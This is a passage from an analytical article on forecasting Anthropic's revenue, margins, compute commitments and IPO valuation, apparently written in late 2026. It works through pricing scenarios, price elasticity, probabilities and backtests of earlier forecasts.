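| $4 / $20 | Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon |
| $2 / $10 | Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.2 Sol |
| $0.10 / $0.50 | Claude Haiku 5.5 (shorter prompts), GPT-6 Luna |

Companies may charge matching prices because competition is fierce and any company that charged more would lose customers. They may also do so because they have stopped undercutting one another and compete on quality instead. The price cuts since September make the first explanation more likely for now. If the cuts stop while serving costs keep falling, margins will grow even if no company raises its prices.

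### What Anthropic's retention and concentration show

Sacra puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900%. This measure is usually what a company's customers from a year ago pay now, divided by what they paid then, so Anthropic's customers from autumn 2025 would be paying about nine times as much. Before the filing, PitchBook had estimated 140% to 170% and gave Anthropic its highest score for revenue quality on that basis.

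If the 900% applies to quarterly revenue, customers from the third quarter of 2025 paid about $12.4 billion a year later, nearly three-quarters of the total, and new customers paid the other $4.5 billion. In that case, many of the 11,900 customers paying at least $100,000, up from 950, were probably small customers a year earlier.

Anthropic's retention figure is good evidence that customers who tried Claude found more uses for it, but it is weak evidence of lock-in. If 100 customers each paid $1 a year ago, retention is 900% whether all of them stay and pay $9 each or 40 leave and the other 60 pay $15 each. Gross retention, the share of last year's revenue that remains before counting any increases, would be better evidence of lock-in. It can't go above 100%, and it would show how much business Anthropic lost.

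Retention is also weak evidence of how customers respond to higher prices, because most list prices fell or stayed the same over the year. The exception is large firms' change from fixed fees to usage billing in spring 2026, which raised the price for their heaviest users several times over. Part of the 900% must come from that change. If the affected firms kept using Claude as heavily, that would be the best available evidence of pricing power, but Anthropic doesn't report figures for them separately.

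Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and none accounted for more than 10%. Anthropic must be counting the firms that use Claude rather than the cloud partners that resell it, because three partners handled nearly half its sales, so at least one of them would be above 10%. The top five's share fell to 21% in the third quarter, which implies it was about 29% in the first half.

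At the third-quarter pace, the five customers spend an average of $2.8 billion a year each. A customer that large can bargain, and a 20% discount for one of them would cost Anthropic about $570 million a year. It could also afford to build its own model for routine work, since a large training run costs a few hundred million dollars. Concentration therefore shows how much revenue Anthropic could lose at once, but not how likely that loss is. The smallest customers are less able to negotiate, but they supply only about a quarter of revenue.

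### Are AI models a commodity?

Some investors argue that AI models will become commodities, as solar panels did. If customers regard the models as interchangeable, each company can win sales by undercutting the others until the price falls to the cost of serving one more request, which would leave nothing to pay for developing the next model.

The price of a fixed level of capability tends to fall. The Toulouse economists note that the price of GPT-4-level capability fell about 90% in its first 16 months on the market.

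Frontier models don't fit the argument so far. Throughout 2025, most tokens went to the more expensive models, despite a 90% price gap between models that were equally capable on benchmarks. In *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, whoisnnamdi concludes from this that customers care about much more than measured intelligence. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis still report the 90% gap in the journal version of their study, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*. Anthropic's 85% margin on serving is also far above what a commodity seller could earn. Du found almost no trend in flagship prices, partly because models that reason at length before answering cost on average 31.5 times as much as those that don't.

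Benchmarks may measure capability poorly, so that open-weight models that seem equal are actually worse. That would explain the price gap without any loyalty or lock-in, and the gap would close as soon as an open-weight model was equally good at real work. There isn't yet enough evidence to distinguish this explanation from a lasting preference for established suppliers.

The leaders also have to keep improving their models to keep their advantage. On OpenRouter in 2025, the most-used model usually kept its position for only a few months, and none of the ten most-used models in December had existed ten months earlier. If Anthropic stopped improving its models, its customers could wait for a cheaper equivalent. Serving customers cost Anthropic about 15% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, so if it had to match an open-weight price 90% below its own, it would lose money on each request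 unless it found a cheaper way to serve them.

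## How can these pieces be joined into one forecast?

Growth, prices, serving costs and compute contracts fit together in three lines of arithmetic:

revenue = sum over customer groups of (customers × usage per customer × effective price)

serving cost = total usage × compute per token × price of compute

operating result = revenue − serving cost − development − other costs

Anthropic's 11,900 largest customers accounted for 74% of its $35.3 billion of revenue in the year to September 2026, or about $2.2 million each. The 40 million smaller customers paid about $230 each. We can split these amounts into usage and price with the 200-call agent task, which uses 6.2 million tokens and costs $3.74 on Claude Sonnet 5.5, or 60 cents per million tokens. If all of a large customer's usage had the same mix of tokens, $2.2 million would buy about 3.6 trillion of them. If serving costs are 15% of revenue,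 Anthropic spends 9 cents to serve a million of those tokens, enough to rent a $4.30-an-hour chip for 75 seconds. If chip rents doubled and token prices stayed the same, serving them would cost 18 cents, or 30% of revenue.

SemiAnalysis builds its model of Anthropic this way, by product, tier and customer type. The split matters because a large firm responds to the price per token, while a subscriber responds to the fee and the usage limit. Outsiders have enough data for two groups, metered customers and subscribers. The table lists the inputs for a forecast to 2030.

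| Input | Value | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue, first nine months of 2026 | $33.2 billion, 79% of it metered | Filed |
| Revenue, fourth quarter of 2026 | $20.3 billion | Estimate, from October's run rate |
| Compute due by the end of 2030 | $451.6 billion | Filed, but the split between years is an estimate |
| Serving cost | 15% of revenue | Filed, first half of 2026 only |
| Cloud partners' share | 10% of revenue | Estimate |
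| Staff, sales and administration | 23% of revenue | Estimate, from third-quarter accounts without the donation charge |
| Price elasticity | 1.1 | Estimate, from other companies' models |
| Fall in serving cost per unit of usage | 25% a year | Guess |
| Growth in usage at 2026 prices | 2.2 times in 2027, then 1.7, 1.4 and 1.25 | Guess |
| Compute for development | $60 billion in 2027, then $90 billion, $100 billion and $110 billion | Guess |

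Filings establish the starting point well, but the forecast to 2030 depends mostly on the values in the last four rows, none of which comes from a filing.

### Adding price changes

A company that changes its price also changes how much it sells. The usual way to model this is

new usage = old usage × (new price ÷ old price)^(−elasticity)

Suppose a company sells 100 units at $10 each and each costs $5 to serve, so its gross profit is $500. It then raises the price to $15.

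| Case | Units sold | Revenue | Serving cost | Profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price of $10 | 100 | $1,000 | $500 | $500 |
| Price of $15, elasticity 1.2 | 61.5 | $922 | $307 | $615 |
| Price of $15, elasticity 2 | 44.4 | $667 | $222 | $444 |

At an elasticity of 1.2, the price rise lowers revenue by 8% and raises profit by 23%. The margin per unit doubles from $5 to $10, so profit rises if the company keeps more than half its usage, but revenue rises only if the company keeps more than two-thirds. For any elasticity between 1 and about 1.7, a forecaster should expect lower revenue and higher profit.

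(Multiplying the 50% rise by an elasticity of 2 would suggest that the company loses every customer. That shortcut works only for small price changes.)

Anthropic's serving cost is $1.50 on a $10 price, so the same rise to $15 lifts its margin from $8.50 to $13.50. Anthropic would earn more in total if it kept more than 63% of its usage, which requires an elasticity below about 1.14.

### Three scenarios to 2030

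The scenarios start from estimated 2026 revenue of $53.5 billion and measure usage in units that cost customers $1 on average in 2026. If prices never changed, the growth rates in the table of inputs would take revenue to $118 billion in 2027, $200 billion in 2028, $280 billion in 2029 and $350 billion in 2030. The 2028 figure is at the top of the $190 billion to $200 billion forecast range that investors were using in August 2026, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext. The slowdown after that roughly follows the path You and Bye expect of a maturing industry, in which annual growth falls from 100% to 50% and then to between 20% and 30%.

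Partners take 10% of revenue in every scenario. Staff, sales and administration take 23% of what revenue would have been at unchanged prices, because a price cut doesn't reduce the payroll. The scenarios differ as follows:

- **Prices follow cost down.** Effective prices fall 25% a year, as fast as serving costs. All the leading companies cut together.
- **Limits tighten while list prices hold.** Metered prices stay at 2026 levels, and the other leaders hold theirs too. In 2027 Anthropic cuts subscribers' allowances by a fifth and 5% of them leave. Subscribers account for 46% of serving costs.
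- **List prices rise after a rival leaves.** Prices follow cost down until the end of 2028, when a large competitor gives up. Anthropic's usage jumps 20%, less than the 30–40% Grab gained in Singapore, because Google and open-weight models remain. It raises prices 30% in 2029 and holds them in 2030.

| 2030 | Prices follow cost | Limits tighten | Rival leaves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usage, compared with 2026 | 23 times | about 6 times | 11 times |
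| Revenue | $393 billion | $346 billion | $434 billion |
| Serving cost | $59 billion | $15 billion | $28 billion |
| Operating result | $104 billion | $107 billion | $172 billion |

Profit is almost the same whether prices are cut by two-thirds or held steady. With an elasticity of 1.1, the cut raises revenue slightly, but serving the extra tokens costs about as much as the added revenue. The two cases need very different amounts of hardware, so the choice matters a lot to chip makers and cloud companies.

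The tighter limits lower Anthropic's 2030 profit by about $1.5 billion, because serving is so cheap by then that the lost fees exceed the savings on compute. Limits would make more sense while chips are scarce.

Almost all the gain in the last scenario comes from the rival's customers. If Anthropic picked them up and prices kept falling with cost, it would make $163 billion in 2030. If it instead stopped cutting prices in 2028 and never raised them, it would make $173 billion. The 30% price rise reduces the $173 billion by about $1 billion. Anthropic's high margin makes the case for price reversion weaker than the one people usually make about subsidised platforms.

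### Can each scenario pay for the compute?

Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027. Spreading the remaining $380.9 billion evenly from then to the end of 2030 gives $117 billion a year. The table compares this with the money left for compute after paying partners, staff and other costs.

| | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute due | $82 billion | $117 billion | $117 billion | $117 billion |
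| Left, prices follow cost | $82 billion | $145 billion | $210 billion | $273 billion |
| Left, limits tighten | $78 billion | $132 billion | $185 billion | $231 billion |
| Left, rival leaves | $82 billion | $145 billion | $248 billion | $310 billion |

Anthropic's finances are tightest in 2027, when it roughly breaks even or loses about $5 billion. After that, it can easily pay for the compute it has already ordered. But it would also have to sign new contracts to serve this much usage and keep developing models, so the operating results above count planned compute spending whenever it exceeds the amount due on existing orders.

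If revenue instead stayed at October's $81 billion, Anthropic would be short by about $36 billion in 2027 and $71 billion in each later year. It had roughly $235 billion in cash and short-term investments after its November listing, so the money would run out in late 2030.

Anthropic could avoid some of these payments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that about $213.8 billion of the total is for contracts that Anthropic can end or that start only if certain conditions hold. If all of that were due before 2031, the unavoidable amount would be about $238 billion, a little over half of the $451.6 billion. But the total leaves out another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under deals with no fixed price. A forecaster should therefore treat $117 billion a year as the middle of a wide range.

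### Which input matters most?

In the scenario where prices follow cost, the operating result in 2030 is $104 billion. The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

| Input | Low case | High case | Operating result in 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price elasticity | 0.8 | 1.4 | $18 billion to $226 billion |
| Growth in usage after 2027 | 1.3 times a year | 2, 1.5 and 1.25 times | $27 billion to $181 billion |
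| Yearly fall in serving cost | 10% | 40% | $41 billion to $139 billion |
| Compute for development in 2030 | $150 billion | $70 billion | $64 billion to $144 billion |
| Yearly fall in price | 35% | 15% | $73 billion to $112 billion |

Elasticity has the largest effect here because prices fall by 68% in four years, and a small error in elasticity compounds with each cut. If Anthropic holds its list prices, elasticity has almost no effect, and usage growth matters most, with results ranging from about $29 billion to $183 billion. Usage growth has one of the largest effects in both cases, so it deserves most of a forecaster's time.

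Elasticity is also hard to separate from growth that would have happened anyway, since usage grew in 2026 while prices fell. A forecaster who uses the 2026 growth rate and then adds a response to that year's price cuts counts part of the growth twice.

Bad inputs can also occur together. If usage grows only 1.3 times a year after 2027 and elasticity is 0.8, Anthropic loses $36 billion in 2030. It would probably cut development long before then, though the contracts limit how much it could cut. This combination is plausible because rivals would cut prices to win customers when demand is weak. Damodaran (2026), in *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives*, raises a related risk that spending on AI agents may fall in a recession, which none of the three scenarios includes.

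### Assigning probabilities

The easiest scenario to start with is the one that requires the most events. For prices to rise after a rival leaves, a large rival has to leave by 2028 and Anthropic then has to raise its prices. If the exit has a 15% chance, and the price rise has a 60% chance once the rival has left, the scenario has a 9% chance. Both inputs are judgements, but estimating them separately makes them easier to debate, and their product is usually lower than a direct estimate of the whole scenario.

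A forecaster can split the other 91% using the record of earlier platforms, where falling costs led to falling prices about two-thirds of the time. That gives a 61% chance that prices follow costs and a 30% chance that list prices stay steady while limits tighten. Because the record contains so few cases, a forecaster could reasonably put the chance that prices follow costs anywhere between 45% and 75%.

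With these weights, the average operating result for 2030 is about $111 billion. This average doesn't show most of the uncertainty, because two of the three scenarios give nearly the same profit. Assigning probabilities to growth changes the forecast more. Suppose there is a 30% chance of slow growth, 45% of middling growth and 25% of fast growth. If prices follow cost, the average result is then about $100 billion, with a 30% chance of $27 billion or less.

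The probabilities should change as evidence comes in. Suppose the chance that none of the three leaders cuts the list price of its main models by the end of 2027 is 80% if list prices are going to hold, and 20% in each of the other two scenarios. If 2027 passes without a cut, the probability of steady list prices rises from 30% to 63%, and the probability that prices follow cost falls from 61% to 32%. A forecaster who decides on the 80% and 20% beforehand can't reinterpret the evidence to suit the original view.

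Probabilities also need to be attached to claims that anyone can check later, such as "Anthropic's mid-range model will cost less than $2 per million input tokens on 31 December 2027". A common score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim comes true and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who said 70% scores 0.09 if it comes true and 0.49 if it doesn't, and a lower average over many claims is better.

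### Testing the model on 2024 to 2026

A fair test uses only what a forecaster knew at the time. The table applies two simple rules to the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic. One repeats the previous year's growth multiple, and the other cuts it by a third.

| Forecast | Same growth | Growth slows by a third | Actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Made January 2025, for January 2026 | $20 billion | $13 billion | $30 billion |
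| Made January 2026, for the end of October 2026 | $109 billion | $78 billion | $131 billion |

Both rules gave forecasts that were too low in both tests, and assuming a slowdown made the error much worse. The scenarios above all assume a slowdown, so they may be too low as well. But there were only two tests, and they overlap with the spread of coding agents, which may have been a one-off. Growth had also already slowed by the autumn.

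Anthropic's own short-range forecast was more accurate. It projected revenue of at least $10.9 billion and an operating profit of $559 million for the second quarter of 2026. The filed results were $11.6 billion and $974 million, so revenue was 6% above the projection and profit 74% above it. The percentage error is typically larger for profit when profit is a small difference between large revenue and large costs.

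A test should also score the parts of a model separately, because their errors can cancel. Applying Anthropic's second-quarter operating margin of 8.4% to third-quarter revenue would have predicted a profit of $1.43 billion, which matches the actual figure without the donation charge. But compute cost $1.7 billion more than second-quarter ratios implied, and other costs were $1.7 billion lower than they implied. The model would probably have failed in the next quarter.

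In the title of its July 2026 article, SemiAnalysis put third-quarter profit above $1 billion. That was right if it meant profit before the donation charge, but the reported figure was a loss of $567 million. A forecast has to name its measure of profit in advance, because otherwise its author can later pick whichever one fits.

PitchBook set itself a better test in June. It put Anthropic's compute cost at 71 cents per dollar of revenue in the first quarter and projected 56 cents for the second. It wrote that a rise in the third quarter would mean the improvement had been a matter of timing. The filed figures for the three quarters were 72, 48 and 58 cents. The cost did rise, but short-term compute explains much of the increase, so the test was less conclusive than PitchBook expected.

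Long-range projections have been the least accurate. Anthropic's revenue run rate passed its 2028 revenue target two years early. According to Futurum Group, Anthropic also told investors it projected $17 billion of cash flow in 2028, with its gross margin rising from about 50% to 77%. Its margin on serving customers was already 85% in the first half of 2026, although the projection may define margin differently.

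### Common errors

Suppose customers spent $100 million on Google's Gemini 4 Argon in November 2026, the last month of its half-price offer. Multiplying by 12 gives annualised revenue of $1.2 billion, but the price per token doubles in December.

If the forecaster doubles the price but holds usage fixed, the $1.2 billion becomes $2.4 billion. With an elasticity of 1.1, customers cut their usage by 53% and revenue for the year is $1.12 billion. If they can easily switch to a rival and the elasticity is 2, revenue is $0.6 billion. The annualised promotional figure of $1.2 billion is close to the result at 1.1 only because it ignores both the price rise and the fall in usage, which nearly offset each other.

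Gundlach and colleagues report a 4.6-fold yearly fall in the price of open-weight models. That figure already includes the effect of cheaper hardware, so a forecast that adjusts for hardware separately counts it twice. At the reported rate, a task that costs $10 would cost $2.17 a year later. Dividing again by 1.43 for better chips gives $1.52, which is 30% too low.

Forecasters can make the same mistake with price and usage. In the scenario where prices follow cost, usage grows 23-fold because tokens get much cheaper. A forecaster who multiplies that usage by 2026 prices gets 2030 revenue of $1.24 trillion instead of $393 billion. Forecasters have to choose how to divide each fall in cost between lower prices for customers and higher margins for the company.

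### What $83 a share assumes

A forecaster can also work backwards from the price investors pay to the revenue and margin they must expect. On 17 November 2026, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gave a price range of $70 to $78 a share for 825 million shares. The next day Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, which valued it at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). Seven strategic partners, including Google and Nvidia, agreed to buy another $26 billion of non-voting stock at the same price. Some of them also supply Anthropic, so the price they agreed to pay is weaker evidence of its value.

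Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. The first trade was at $111.50 (Euronews, *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut*, 2026), which corresponds to a valuation of about $2.0 trillion. The shares closed at just over $97 (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026), or about $1.75 trillion.

The valuation depends on which shares are counted. Ehsan counted only existing shares and calculated a value of $916 billion to $1.02 trillion at $70 to $78 a share. On that basis, $83 a share would give about $1.09 trillion. The $1.5 trillion figure implies about 18 billion shares, because it includes those that Anthropic will issue to holders of options, convertible notes and similar rights. These holders will share in future profits, so the larger figure is the right one for working backwards.

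Damodaran, who teaches valuation at New York University, gave a simple method in an August 2026 presentation, *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!*. For a $2 trillion company, a 10% yearly return and an after-tax operating margin of 30%, he got required revenue of about $1.2 trillion if the AI market matures in ten years. The numbers fit this formula, with growth of 3% a year after maturity:

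required revenue = value today × (1 + return)^years × (return − later growth) ÷ after-tax margin

For $1.5 trillion and ten years, the formula gives 1.5 × 2.59 × 0.07 ÷ 0.30, or about $0.91 trillion. It ignores profits earned during those ten years, which may not be large for a company spending this much on development.

| Share price | Value | Revenue needed in 2036, 30% margin | Revenue needed in 2036, 20% margin |
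| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $83, the listing price | $1.50 trillion | $0.91 trillion | $1.36 trillion |
| $97, first close | $1.75 trillion | $1.06 trillion | $1.59 trillion |
| $111.50, first trade | $2.02 trillion | $1.22 trillion | $1.83 trillion |

About $235 billion of the value at $83 is cash, so the business has to justify roughly a sixth less than the first row shows. But if investors want a 12% annual return instead of 10%, the $0.91 trillion becomes $1.4 trillion.

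The scenario where prices follow cost reaches $393 billion in 2030. To reach $0.91 trillion in 2036, revenue would then have to grow 15% a year. But that scenario's after-tax margin is only about 21%, assuming a 21% tax rate, and at that margin revenue would have to grow 22% a year. So $83 requires a company with nearly $400 billion in sales to keep growing quickly for six more years, though not as fast as in 2026.

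If growth instead fell to 3% after 2030, the same 10% return would support a value, including the cash, of about $1.0 trillion in the scenario where prices follow cost and $1.1 trillion in the one where limits tighten. Only the scenario where a rival leaves would support the listing price, with a value of about $1.6 trillion. Investors therefore seem to be assuming faster growth well beyond 2030, a better margin than in 2026, or fewer competitors.

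PitchBook reached a similar conclusion in June. Using a 12% return, it estimated that to be worth $1.15 trillion to $1.65 trillion, the company would need 2030 revenue of $400 billion to $500 billion, a gross margin of at least 55%, and free cash flow of 40% to 45% of revenue. It valued the company at only $180 billion to $290 billion if the gross margin was under 35%. The listing price falls within PitchBook's most optimistic case.

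Comparing Anthropic with other companies on earnings gives an easier target. Fortune (2026) notes that the average Nasdaq 100 company trades at about 34 times last year's earnings and 25 times next year's. At those multiples, a $1.5 trillion valuation requires yearly profit of $44 billion to $60 billion, which the scenario where prices follow cost reaches in 2029. But Anthropic isn't earning that now, and an investor who buys at $1.5 trillion today would make no return if the company were still worth $1.5 trillion in 2029.

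Damodaran's valuation in late October came to $1.48 trillion, almost exactly the listing value. According to the Chinese finance site JRJ (2026), it assumes about $1 trillion of revenue in 2036, a 27.5% operating margin and a cost of capital of 9.74%. It also assumes $1 of investment for every $3 of added revenue, or about $315 billion over ten years. His range for 2036 revenue runs from $200 billion to $1.5 trillion, which makes the match with the listing value less reassuring.

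Phalippou (2026), in *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?*, thinks such exercises are close to worthless for a company this young, because the inputs matter far more than the mathematics. The formula supports part of this. Raising the after-tax margin from 20% to 30% adds 50% to the value, while raising later growth from 3% to 3.5% adds only 8%, and nobody yet knows which margin is right. But a forecaster can work backwards from a share price without knowing the margin. The result is a claim about the company in 2036, which its accounts over the next few years can make more or less believable.
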